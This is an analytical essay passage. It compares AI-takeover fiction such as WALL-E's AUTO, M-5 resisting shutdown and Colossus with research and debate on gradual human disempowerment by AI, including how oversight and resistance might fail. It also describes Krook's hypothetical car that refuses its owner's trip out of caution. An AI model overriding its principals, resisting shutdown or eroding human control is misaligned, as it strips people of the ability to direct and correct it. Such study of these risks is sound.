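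| "I, Mudd" | Over 200,000, with one coordinator | Control people by serving them | The androids, and people who like comfort | Confuse the coordinator | Kirk's crew and Mudd | The crew reprogramme them |
| "The Ultimate Computer" | One | Run and protect the ship | Starfleet, briefly | Yes, until M-5 blocks it | Kirk's crew | It shuts itself down |
| "The Machine Stops" | One, worldwide | None that anyone knows | Everyone, until it fails | None | Kuno | It breaks down and people die |

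People beat the machine in five of the seven stories. These stories were chosen because they bear on one argument, not to represent science fiction as a whole, and a different selection would give a different count. But the five victories have a lot in common, and the needs of film and television explain most of the similarities.

### Why the heroes need a machine they can beat

*WALL-E* lasts 98 minutes and an episode of the original *Star Trek* about 50. Both are too short to show a loss of control that takes several generations, and nobody would live through all of it. Writers usually set the loss in the past and have the hero arrive in time for the rescue. Landru took control 6,000 years ago, AUTO has been flying the ship for 700 years, and Vaal has ruled for longer than the villagers can say. Colossus and M-5 do take control on screen, but each does it within days of being switched on.

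A short story has more freedom than a film. Forster can cover years of decay in a sentence, without paying actors to perform it.

The hero also needs an opponent. Buy n Large did far more harm than AUTO, but its chief executive has been dead for centuries and its sales strategy isn't a character the captain can fight. The film-makers gave AUTO a cold voice and hung it from the ceiling like a spider. Mapping Contemporary Cinema, a film criticism website, says the film's simple plot and its division between good and evil seem meant for a younger audience, though adults liked it too.

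To preserve the mystery of why anyone would take the plant, Stanton cut a scene from WALL-E that explained the secret order. In it, AUTO took the plant to a room deep inside the ship and watched videos of Buy n Large's clean-up failing year after year. The audience would have learned early on how a large organisation's mistakes had led to the order. After a test screening in 2007, Stanton also changed who gets badly hurt near the end from EVE to WALL-E, partly to make WALL-E more heroic.

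When one computer runs everything, the heroes can quickly free everybody by switching it off, confusing it with a paradox or shooting it. Even the 200,000 androids in "I, Mudd" depend on one android, Norman. Real organisations rarely depend on a single part in this way. Television writers with small budgets had another reason to have characters destroy a computer by arguing with it, since the scene needs only two actors and a smoke effect.

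In *Star Trek*, the need to reset the story every week is probably the strongest influence on the ending. The crew have to be free, and most of them alive, by the end of the hour because the next episode takes place on another planet. Kirk couldn't stay for ten years to help the villagers vote on whether to keep Vaal. When people with no experience of governing themselves have to start, the episode covers it in a few lines of dialogue or has the crew leave a sociologist behind to help.

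The reset also lets the writers avoid the hardest question, which is whether contented people have lost anything that matters. Starfleet's rule against interfering with other societies ought to make Kirk hesitate before he overthrows a peaceful one. But Landru, using heat beams, and Vaal are both pulling the *Enterprise* out of orbit, so Kirk has to destroy each machine to save his crew, whatever he thinks of the society it runs. Spock and McCoy argue about the question in "The Apple," but Kirk has to save the ship before they settle it.

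*Colossus* could end unhappily because it was a single film and didn't need its characters back for another episode the following week. It kept the other conventions, including a machine that speaks, a brilliant hero and a struggle that lasts only weeks. An unhappy ending therefore doesn't remove Bostrom's good-story bias, because a defiant "Never!" also makes good drama.

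## Where does the argument for gradual disempowerment depart from the films?

Forbin can answer Colossus with "Never!" because he has a single machine to defy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control in which thousands of companies, ministries and households replace people with AI for ordinary reasons, and nothing demands anyone's surrender. Unlike the films, their argument begins with why institutions look after people at all.

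### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues claim that governments, markets and cultures broadly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. Part of the explanation is explicit control, such as voting a government out or shopping elsewhere. The rest is implicit alignment, which means that institutions tend to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, spending or consent.

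Implicit alignment restrains even rulers who care about nobody. A dictator who wants tanks needs miners, welders and crews, so he has to keep many people fed, trained and reasonably loyal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about dictatorships in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but he also takes them as proof that institutions can stray far from what people want while still needing those people. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence".

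AI could end the need for people in the economy, the state and culture. Companies would replace workers first, then the managers who decide what to make. Governments could use AI in place of clerks, tax inspectors, police officers and soldiers, any of whom can now refuse an order or leak it to a newspaper. Culture has so far depended on people to make songs, jokes and arguments, and to like them enough to pass them on. AI systems could increasingly create these, choose who sees them and keep people company.

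Kulveit and colleagues expect explicit control to weaken as well. A person with no income can't take their business elsewhere, and a vote matters only if officials act on it. Officials who ignore an election today risk strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers refusing orders. If none of these would do them much harm, people might still vote without affecting what officials do.

AI would also pursue existing incentives more effectively, including bad ones. An insurer may make more money by rejecting valid claims, but some of its human claims handlers will feel sorry for a widow or worry about going to prison. Software set to minimise payouts has no such restraints unless somebody adds them.

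*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Its abstract has the same two kinds of control, the same three domains and the same irreversible loss as the January preprint. It describes institutions as aligned with human "preferences", while the preprint uses both that word and "human interests", so the change is probably only one of wording. Preferences and interests could still diverge in comfortable disempowerment, since a passenger who has only known a hover chair may prefer to stay in it.

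### A government that doesn't need its workers

According to the lay summary of the conference paper, for example, states that get most of their revenue from taxing AI profits will have little incentive to ensure that their citizens are represented. A hypothetical country shows how this could happen. It has a national income of 100 and taxes both wages and profits at 30%.

| | Labour earns 60, capital 40 | Labour earns 15, capital 85 |
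|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax on profits | 12 | 25.5 |
| Total revenue | 30 | 30 |
| Share of revenue that depends on people working | 60% | 15% |

The government collects 30 in both cases, so it could still feed, house and treat everybody. A government that lets its workers go hungry or unschooled damages the source of most of its money when labour earns 60, but loses very little when labour earns 15, so nothing then compels it to feed them.

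The table understates the change. As long as factories need workers, most of capital's 40 also depends on them, because a factory without workers makes no profit. A general strike therefore threatens nearly all of the government's 30. Once the machines can run themselves, the same strike costs the government 4.5.

Taxing people's spending wouldn't restore the government's dependence on them, because a sales tax on spending from a basic income only returns the government's own money. Owning shares would help more, since shareholders would receive some of the 85 that goes to capital. But a government can confiscate shares more easily than a surgeon's skill, because an automated factory keeps running after the government takes its shares, while a surgeon has to cooperate.

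Some governments already don't depend mainly on their citizens' work for revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most people in these countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens mostly live fairly well. Saudi Arabia is fairly close to comfortable disempowerment, since its citizens pay no income tax on their wages, receive generous public services and have no elected national parliament.

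Norway found a great deal of oil and stayed a democracy, which makes it the obvious counterexample. But it was a democracy long before it found the oil, and its government still taxes wages heavily, so its experience doesn't show that voters can keep control of a state that no longer needs them.

Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion but doubts that taxes matter so much. He alludes to Mitt Romney's remark, during the 2012 presidential campaign, about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people's leverage comes more from what they could do if the system failed them badly enough, such as striking, rebelling or not being there to do the work.

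Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. They do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Explicit control, such as voting, can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while the voting system lasts. But pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and the state still needs those workers. Nobody has seen what happens to an electorate made up almost entirely of people the state doesn't need.

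*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by appealing to explicit control. It says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute money to those who lose their jobs. This answer depends on votes keeping their force whatever happens to the economy. Kulveit and colleagues dispute that, so the reply needs a reason why officials would go on obeying voters.

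### How one loss speeds up the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people losing ground in the economy would find it difficult to protect their jobs through votes or public disapproval of automation, because pressure in the economy, politics or culture spreads to the other two. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend part of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Looser rules and friendlier attitudes then let them replace more people. AI could also give governments unprecedented influence over culture, and citizens would find it harder to organise.

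Whether this becomes a spiral depends on how strongly the domains affect one another. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence in each of the three domains, and AI directly removes 10 points from each. Suppose also that every point lost in one domain costs another *s* points in each of the other two. The total loss in each domain, *x*, is then:

x = 10 + 2sx, which gives x = 10 / (1 − 2s)

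AI directly removes 10 points in each domain, whatever the value of *s*. People's total loss in each domain is 12.5 points if *s* is 0.1, 25 if it is 0.3, and all 100 if it is 0.45.

If *s* is negative, people who lose ground in one domain successfully defend themselves in the others, and the total loss is smaller than 10. Critics who expect resistance have roughly this case in mind. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), one such critique, notes that gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The real relationships are surely less tidy, and nobody has measured anything like *s*. But people who think each domain can be protected separately and people who expect a collapse may simply be assuming different values of *s*.

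*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture matters more than the economy or the state, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern both. It calls culture "the entry point of the disempowerment spiral". As evidence, it says that social media algorithms have radicalised politics, shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites a 2014 source, which is too early to cover most of the elections in that debate. Culture may turn out to matter most, but the spiral doesn't have to start there, because a company can replace its accountants without first changing anyone's values.

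### Many machines and no secret order

*WALL-E* has one autopilot, and *Colossus* has two computers that soon act as one. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the AI systems belong to rival companies and governments. These systems don't have to cooperate, and may compete fiercely.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies sudden and gradual loss of control differently. A sudden loss involves a single capable agent and a fairly direct path to disaster. A gradual loss is unintentional, involves many agents, and results from feedback between them. Chin compares a sudden loss to the 1973 military coup in Chile, and a gradual loss to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one large sale on the American futures market and the reactions of high-frequency trading algorithms set off a fall that erased almost $1 trillion in value. The crash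 lasted less than half an hour, but firms had spent years handing their trading to algorithms.

The crash is a good example of harm that no single machine planned, but not of a lasting loss of control, because prices rebounded almost at once and, as Chin acknowledges, nobody lost any autonomy.

The argument doesn't require AI systems to disobey anyone, misunderstand their instructions or revolt. Nor does it require them to collude, as Mowshowitz replies to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen called the preprint one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but objected that it gave no real reason to think that a critical mass of AI systems would collude against humans. He expected checks and balances to continue, and thought that Chinese and American systems, for example, were unlikely to collude much. But competition between AI systems might even make matters worse, since it gives each owner a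 reason to remove the slow humans from the process.

Cowen also asked when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz concedes that no single body ever was, but says that human preferences, though weighted very unequally, have mostly determined what happened. That seems enough for the argument for gradual disempowerment, because people can lose their collective influence even if no single body was ever in control.

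A more serious disagreement is about ownership. Mowshowitz thinks Cowen assumes that people will own AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz expects people to let many systems act on their own, because those who do will outperform those who don't. He thinks the preprint should have stated this assumption explicitly. If he is wrong and the owners keep control, a small group of people could still disempower everyone else, but humanity as a whole would not lose control to AI.

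In the argument for gradual disempowerment, competition plays the role that the secret directive A113 plays in *WALL-E*. One freight company might require a manager to approve every change of route, which takes an hour, while a rival lets an AI system make the change in a second and charges 8% less. Even if the first company's directors had read Kulveit and colleagues and fully agreed, they would still have to copy their rival, find customers who will pay extra for human judgement, or close.

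Knowledge therefore helps much less than it does in *WALL-E*, where learning about the order is enough to turn the captain against it. The freight directors already understand the problem, but they can't solve it by themselves.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents, so the change may not look like a contest between people and machines at first. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work departs from the values people would otherwise have expressed, important work could drift away from human values even while people still hold all the jobs.

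### Nothing to switch off

The captain of the *Axiom* ends seven centuries of machine control with one switch. In a gradual disempowerment scenario, there might be many working switches, but using one would accomplish little. If a bank turned off its AI systems, its customers would move to another bank. To turn off all AI systems, companies and countries would have to agree to do so and manage without the services those systems provided.

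Mowshowitz thinks it would be much harder to stop people from using AI than to pause its development, which also looks difficult. Kulveit and colleagues propose several partial remedies, including a progressive tax on AI revenues, human oversight of important decisions, and cultural norms that favour human influence, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

Mowshowitz is particularly doubtful about oversight. A human supervisor may know that she makes worse decisions than the system and is the main thing slowing it down. If she argues with it, her employer may replace her. Like the captain, she can switch the system off, but she would probably lose her job for doing so, and the next supervisor would turn it back on.

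People can still control a system that has no single off switch. Nobody can switch off the tax system or the road network, for example, yet people change both through ordinary politics. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need their claim about bargaining power, because it explains why ordinary politics might stop working.

### Bargaining power goes before skill

In the argument, people can lose their bargaining power while they are still capable, whereas the film's best-known image suggests that they grow weak first and then find they can't do without the machines. Suppose a translator's clients discover that AI will do her work for a hundredth of the price. Her French is as good as it was last week, but she can no longer demand a wage or threaten to stop working. She may well forget her French later, when she has no reason to use it.

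The order affects what people should worry about, because literacy and fitness could stay high for years after people had lost much of their economic and political leverage. A country that watched only for helpless citizens would notice that loss late.

This difference also affects who gets the blame. Viewers who see idle passengers in hover chairs may conclude that people will lose control because they are lazy, and that the remedy is to exercise more and spend less time on screens. But the translator's clients still wouldn't pay her if she were fit and well read. In the freight example, the most conscientious manager may be the first to automate, because her job is to keep costs down. On the structural account, personal discipline makes almost no difference, and people have to change the incentives through taxes, ownership, regulation or agreements between rivals.

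Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, gives both explanations. He writes that people will sometimes be "too lazy, tired, or overwhelmed" to make their own decisions. But he also thinks it could be perfectly logical to defer to an AI that is much more intelligent than any human. Insisting on freedom would then mean accepting a worse life. He mentions an analysis of insurance claims in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, so someone could give up driving for safety rather than out of laziness.

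Krook then imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. The refusal might be sensible, and so might similar refusals about jobs, partners and places to live, but together they would leave people unable to direct their own lives. He compares the result to *WALL-E*.

Krook's scenario differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe because his AI does act in everyone's best interests. He compares humanity's position to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers incapable. His example is the singer Britney Spears, who spent 13 years under one and told a judge in 2021 that she just wanted her life back.

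The comparison conveys very well what it is like to have someone else run your life. It is a weaker model of permanent disempowerment, because Spears could appeal to a judge with the power to release her. If an AI system held all of humanity in a conservatorship, there might be no court that could overrule it. Krook expects institutions to start favouring the AI's decisions over human ones, which would make an appeal harder, but he assumes this rather than deriving it.

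Krook also maintains that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. In support, he cites American slaveholders' claim that their slaves were happy, and Frederick Douglass's reply that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass was refuting a lie about how people felt. His reply can't show whether people who really were content would have lost something, which is the harder question about the *Axiom*'s passengers.

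His argument, like Nozick's, is about how individuals live. It would give little comfort to people who chose their own dinners, careers and spouses but had no effect on any law, even though Kulveit and colleagues would count them as disempowered.

### No day of defeat

Colossus announces over the loudspeakers that it has won. A gradual loss of control might have no such moment, so it is hard to fit into a view of catastrophes as events. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". Atoosa Kasirzadeh quotes him in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) as an example of the conventional view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which smaller harms that people usually treat as ethical or social problems build up until they pass critical thresholds.

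In her view, people who study disinformation and people who study extinction, for example, may be working on different stages of the same problem. But accumulation isn't quite the same as gradual disempowerment. Chin, who draws on Kasirzadeh, describes disruptions that weaken a society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, which would give a film-maker a dramatic ending. The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no trigger. People could gradually lose all their influence while the economy grew rapidly and the shops stayed full.

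Mowshowitz separates the day when people die from the earlier point of no return, after which humanity has no realistic way out. That point could pass without anyone noticing. He wrote that it was "not impossible" that humanity had already passed it with the release of the Chinese AI model R1. A sceptic can fairly object that nobody can check whether an unnoticeable defeat has happened. The objection is strongest against people who claim to know that the point has passed. It is weaker against those who say only that it could pass unnoticed, since that possibility is a reason to agree in advance on what to measure.

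Gradual disempowerment could also happen much faster than the decline of the *Axiom*'s passengers, which took seven centuries. Benjamin Todd, who summarised the preprint on social media, said the process might take only 5 to 10 years, and Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come sooner.

### Would the comfort last?

In *WALL-E*, a ship feeds its passengers for 700 years, and the plot needs no reason for it to continue. In reality, this continued provision may be the least secure part of comfortable disempowerment. Chin turns the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues into a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, which pushes people out of economically viable jobs. People at the end of this path are disempowered but not comfortable, because they cannot afford basic survival needs.

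The flowchart represents one scenario, and Chin assigns no probability to it. The scenario also depends on nobody replacing the lost wages. Chin thinks managing the risk would largely mean preventing this last step, by making sure that people's social and economic needs are still met. In the tax example, the government has exactly as much money to do this as before.

Mowshowitz is gloomier about gradual disempowerment. He thinks it "unlikely that humans survive it for long", even if AI systems faithfully follow their users. People need land, energy and food, and competing AI systems would have other uses for all of these. He compares humans to monkeys, saying that checks and balances among people do nothing to keep monkeys alive and that monkeys survive because many people want them to.

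Mowshowitz also quotes an AI researcher known as Davidad, who estimated 1 to 5 years until an irrecoverable loss of control but 10 to 20 years until extinction, partly because robotics is difficult. Mowshowitz found this plausible. If the estimate is roughly right, comfortable disempowerment could describe the years in between, when people would have lost control but still be living comfortably.

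The disagreement is partly about prices. Suppose it costs 20 out of a national income of 100 to keep everybody comfortable. If machines multiply that income by ten and prices stay the same, the cost falls to 2% of income, and a government or a few rich owners could pay it without much sacrifice. But people and machines both need land and energy. If demand from machines also raises the price of everything people need tenfold, the cost stays at 20%, and somebody has to go on paying it for a population that offers nothing in return.

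Comfort might last if the people or machines in charge cared about human welfare, as Krook's benevolent AI does, or if strong rules from an earlier period still bound them. Mowshowitz may be too quick to dismiss these possibilities. People do look after animals, relatives and strangers who can't repay them, though when they keep animals such as monkeys, they also decide how many to keep and where.

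### What the films get right

Despite these differences, the stories make some good observations. The captain in *WALL-E* has an impressive title and almost nothing to decide, which is how explicit control would look once it no longer had any real effect. Kirk keeps his rank and pay under M-5 but still minds being unnecessary. The androids in "I, Mudd" understand that good service can make people dependent, although they do this on purpose, whereas a real market could do it without anyone intending to.

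*WALL-E*'s backstory is closer to the argument than its plot is. By the time the ship leaves, Buy n Large's power over the economy, government and culture appears to have merged into one. A film about how that happened would have been a much better guide to gradual disempowerment.

"The Machine Stops" is closer still, because Forster manages without a villain and doesn't let the comfort last.

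## Would people resist, as the films suppose?

Kuno is almost the only person in "The Machine Stops" who resists, and he achieves nothing. In *WALL-E* and *Star Trek* resistance works, but a hero and a few friends do nearly all of it while the people whose lives are at stake mostly watch. The *Axiom*'s passengers never strike, vote or petition against AUTO. In "The Apple", Kirk frees the villagers by shutting them in a hut so that they can't feed the machine that rules them.

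Real societies have more often changed course because large numbers of people organised themselves into unions, parties and campaigns. This takes years, which makes it hard to dramatise. *Colossus* comes closest to showing it, since scientists, programmers and technicians in two countries work together against the machine, but they lose. The stories mostly illustrate the hope that somebody else would resist on people's behalf, so they don't support, even as illustrations, the idea that ordinary people would organise and win.

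Kulveit and colleagues describe hardly any resistance. In his August 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that this makes their scenario implausible.

### A society without brakes

Jedlička criticises in detail the account by Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, in which society is like a frog in slowly heating water.

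Both accounts rely on feedback, but Jedlička says that all of it makes matters worse. Engineers call this positive feedback. A thermostat provides negative feedback by switching off the heating when a room is warm. The social equivalent would be job losses that produce an angry movement, which wins a law that slows the losses. He finds nothing like this in either scenario.

Jedlička traces the gap to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. A weaker version holds that society has some influence on technology, but less than technology has on society. Jedlička prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who writes that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People therefore have a choice both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it.

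His other main complaint is that both scenarios leave out conflict. They draw on theories that treat society as interlocking systems, and sociologists have long criticised such theories for neglecting what people do on purpose. He thinks the scenarios therefore depict people as onlookers.

Kulveit and colleagues list several ways in which people deliberately steer the economy, including boycotts, strikes and refusing to work in certain industries, so it is a little unfair to say that their account leaves people no way to resist. But they argue that AI would weaken each of these methods. A harmful industry that nobody wants to join could use competent AI workers, and a union would lose leverage once the employer had an alternative to its members. They also say that people would "not necessarily" notice the process and coordinate to stop it.

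So they do describe a society with checks, but they expect those checks to fail over time. Jedlička makes a stronger point when he says that they say little about what people would do while the checks still worked. According to him, they mention revolution only briefly and assume that AI-equipped security forces would hold it off.

### How people might change the course

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could divert, reverse or interrupt a gradual slide. One is interpretation: people act on what they believe is happening, and their actions can have real effects even if the belief is false. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A company might dismiss 1,000 people because its managers made bad decisions, but if the public blames AI, the dismissals will strengthen a movement against AI. A forecast of disempowerment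 could even turn out false because it alarmed enough people.

Beliefs have little effect until people organise around them, a step Jedlička calls mobilisation. He imagines two opposing blocs. "AI-loyalists" would include the employees, suppliers and investors whose living depends on AI's continued growth, and "anti-AI radicals" would come from people who had lost jobs or autonomy. He already sees small beginnings of mobilisation in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and strikes in the creative industries. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won some limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whom AI threatens may organise better than earlier generations of displaced workers.

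His main precedents are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers broke threshing machines from 1830 onward. He says their direct impact was often short-lived, but that they show how reliably disruptive technology provokes organised resistance.

The Luddites and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines show that people resist, but the dispute is more about whether resistance works. The Luddites faced thousands of soldiers and a new law that made frame-breaking a capital crime, and the textile industry mechanised anyway. The labourers had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose book Jedlička cites, thought that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years, plausibly because farmers who could thresh without the labourers in winter still needed them for the next harvest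 and had to live among them.

Jedlička's next mechanism is lock-in, in which early choices become hard to reverse once other things depend on them. It can work for or against resistance. Britain's early railway companies laid tracks of different widths until Parliament set a standard width for new lines in 1846. Some wider track survived until 1892, but the standard outlasted everyone who had voted for it. An early rule that some decisions need a human signature could last just as long. But if hospitals, courts and tax offices all rebuild themselves around AI first, lock-in will make AI harder for its opponents to remove.

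Countries also differ. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, to absorb job losses with less turmoil than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what people say about it. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. But these differences help people only if the cautious countries can stay cautious, and those that automate faster may pressure them economically or militarily.

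The last two mechanisms are psychological. People may become attached to AI systems that keep them company or help raise them. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and used them as a source of security when their mothers were away. On the other hand, people who feel that something is taking away a freedom they value often try to get it back, which psychologists call reactance. An AI system could provoke this reaction by nagging people, watching them or forbidding them to do things.

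People have already protested successfully out of attachment, but on behalf of an AI model. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, discussed the case that year in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with a podcast. He said so many users had formed intense relationships with the old model that the company couldn't ignore the outcry. The users had leverage because OpenAI wanted their business, and they used it to keep GPT-4o available.

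### Would comfortable people bother?

Most of Jedlička's mechanisms depend on people having a grievance. He expects an anti-AI movement if people lose jobs and autonomy and governments fail to respond with measures such as redistribution or protected roles. In comfortable disempowerment, governments do respond, at least with money. The Luddites were defending their livelihoods, and it is much less clear that they would have broken machines if the mill owners had paid them a good pension.

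His critique is therefore stronger against the harsh version of gradual disempowerment, in which people can't afford necessities, than against the version in *WALL-E*. Reactance is the main exception, because people can resent losing a freedom even when they are well fed. Kirk resents M-5 for roughly this reason. But people can hardly resent losing a freedom they never had, and by the second or third generation almost everyone might be in that position.

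Duvenaud expects life on a basic income to be far less placid. He told 80,000 Hours that people with no other income would have to campaign for a larger share, and that many would become more or less full-time activists. Every group would compete with the others for money that none of them had produced. There would be plenty of resistance, but people would direct most of it at each other, and the winners would get more money without anyone gaining more say over the machines.

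### Resistance needs leverage

Duvenaud's main reply to people who expect a revolt is that resistance needs leverage, which AI would take away. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours. He said he wouldn't be very scared of a government run by machines if people were still indispensable, and would be much more scared of a human government that didn't need them.

His examples come mostly from Canada. He believes that public health officials would have preferred longer lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the government shortened them because it needed people back at work. He also recalls the truckers who drove to the capital in 2022 to protest against a vaccine requirement at the border, and honked for weeks. He says that in future nobody will have a big truck, and that governments will find it much easier to take away any other means of civil disobedience.

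The truckers are a weaker example than he suggests. The government used emergency powers to clear them out and kept the border rule for months afterward, so their big trucks got them attention but not what they had asked for.

His point about soldiers is stronger. Coup plotters today have to win over many commanders and troops, any of whom may refuse. If the army consists of robots, the plotters need only the few people with administrator access.

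Duvenaud also explains why seeing the danger might not be enough. When muskets made mass armies more effective than knights, Prussia's elite didn't want to educate the peasants who would carry them. But states with educated soldiers were winning, so the elite gave way. Duvenaud takes this account from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and thinks the same pressure could work in reverse once educated citizens no longer make a country stronger. If he is right, popular resistance may fail too, since the Prussian elite had far more power than a crowd of protesters and still couldn't hold out against competition.

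Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, objected that people who were supposed to be losing their power would also have more free time than ever and AI systems to help them organise. Duvenaud answered that this was why governments would crack down. A state can tolerate protest when most people have to be at work on Monday, he argued, but not when 30% or 40% of the population is free to block roads all day. Wiblin doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force every government to crack down, especially while people still had money and an interest in defending their rights.

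Wiblin seems to have the stronger argument here, at least for rich democracies in the early years. Duvenaud himself calls AI advice the biggest reason for hope, because it could help people see trouble coming and act together. But he worries that governments will keep fully capable systems for themselves and give everyone else versions that refuse to help organise an effective protest. That could happen, but only if voters allowed it.

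The reply also treats being needed as people's only source of power, but the ability to cause trouble is another. A saboteur who corrupts training data doesn't need to be useful to anyone, and neither does a village that blocks the only road to a power station. Duvenaud expects governments to find such tactics much easier to suppress than they do now. He may be right, but that is a claim about policing, and it doesn't follow from the decline in the value of labour.

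### When would they resist?

People could resist fiercely and still fail if they waited too long. The table illustrates this with invented figures. It assumes that a strike halts output in proportion to the share of people who join it and the share of output that still depends on people.

| Year | Output that depends on people | Willing to strike if life gets hard | Output they can halt | Willing to strike if life stays comfortable | Output they can halt |
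|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 15 | 5% | 80% | 4% | 5% | 0.25% |

If life gets hard, people grow angrier throughout, but strikers' power peaks around year 10 and then collapses. By year 15, four in five people are willing to strike, but they can halt less than half as much as before. If life stays comfortable, strikers' power only declines.

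Duvenaud accepts that people could still save themselves if leaders and everyone else saw the danger and coordinated "early enough and hard enough", as he told 80,000 Hours. People have a lot of influence today but are bad at coordinating, especially between countries. AI may later make agreements much easier to reach and enforce, but by then people may have too little influence to shape them. He doesn't claim to know whether coordination will get easier before people lose that influence.

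Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a supposed threshold after which AI transforms everything. Jedlička argues that expecting this threshold can cause an abrupt change in how society behaves, which can redirect or even stop AI before the threshold is reached. This is the best available answer to Duvenaud, because people who expect the threshold can act while employers, armies and tax offices still need them.

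People might not resist, though. They would have to make real sacrifices to prevent a loss that hadn't happened yet, and Jedlička's own example of fossil fuels shows how entrenched a technology can become before people recognise the harm. He also concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the people it was aimed at, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolution erupts, apparently out of nowhere. If Duvenaud is right about leverage, a revolution that late would come at close to the worst possible time.

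Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment followed by something quicker, such as a coup. He thinks a coup would be easier by then because people would already have lost touch with the institutions that might have stopped it.

The films are probably nearer the truth about whether people would fight back, since people have resisted far smaller changes. They are much less reliable about when resistance would work. AUTO can still be switched off after 700 years, and Landru falls after 6,000. The timing in *Colossus* is more realistic. Forbin and his colleagues are brave, skilled and well organised, but they gave up their leverage when they sealed the computer inside the mountain, before any of them knew they would need it.

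### Resistance in 2026

Both sides can find support in the events of 2026. In July, AI company employees wrote a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Some developers paused parts of their work, some American states passed laws on auditing AI, and Texas paused approvals for data centres. Meanwhile, more firms adopted AI, and some of the promises governments obtained from AI companies were voluntary and had no legal force.

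The employees have the most obvious leverage, because their companies can't yet build AI without them. But they don't withhold any work by signing a letter, and research staff could lose this leverage early if AI learns to do AI research. The developers' pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for anyone to stop, but they are poor evidence of popular resistance, because a company that pauses its own work can also decide when to resume.

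The audit laws show that elected officials can still impose duties on AI companies. The Texas pause may be the most interesting case, whatever the motive for it, because it doesn't depend on anyone's labour. Data centres need land, electricity and permission to build, and a government can refuse permission even if it has no other power over the company. The company can then try another state or country.

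A voluntary accord is a much weaker restraint, because a company can keep its promise while doing so is easy and abandon it when a rival gets ahead, which is when the promise would matter.

The growth in adoption is hard to weigh against these events because the two mostly concern different things. The letter, the pauses and the audits were largely about how developers build and test powerful systems, while the argument of Kulveit and colleagues is about what happens when ordinary organisations use such systems in place of people. An insurance company can keep replacing its claims handlers during a pause in training, using the models it already has. Even Jedlička, who expects resistance to grow, says that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

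## What evidence could take the films' place?

Jedlička expects people to resist, while Duvenaud expects them to lose the means to do so. No film can show which of them is right, so a writer who drops *WALL-E* from the argument needs observations of real people. Researchers have plenty of data on whether AI makes people less skilled, much less on whether it leads them into decisions they regret, and almost none on whether it reduces their influence over their society.

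### Doctors who look for polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

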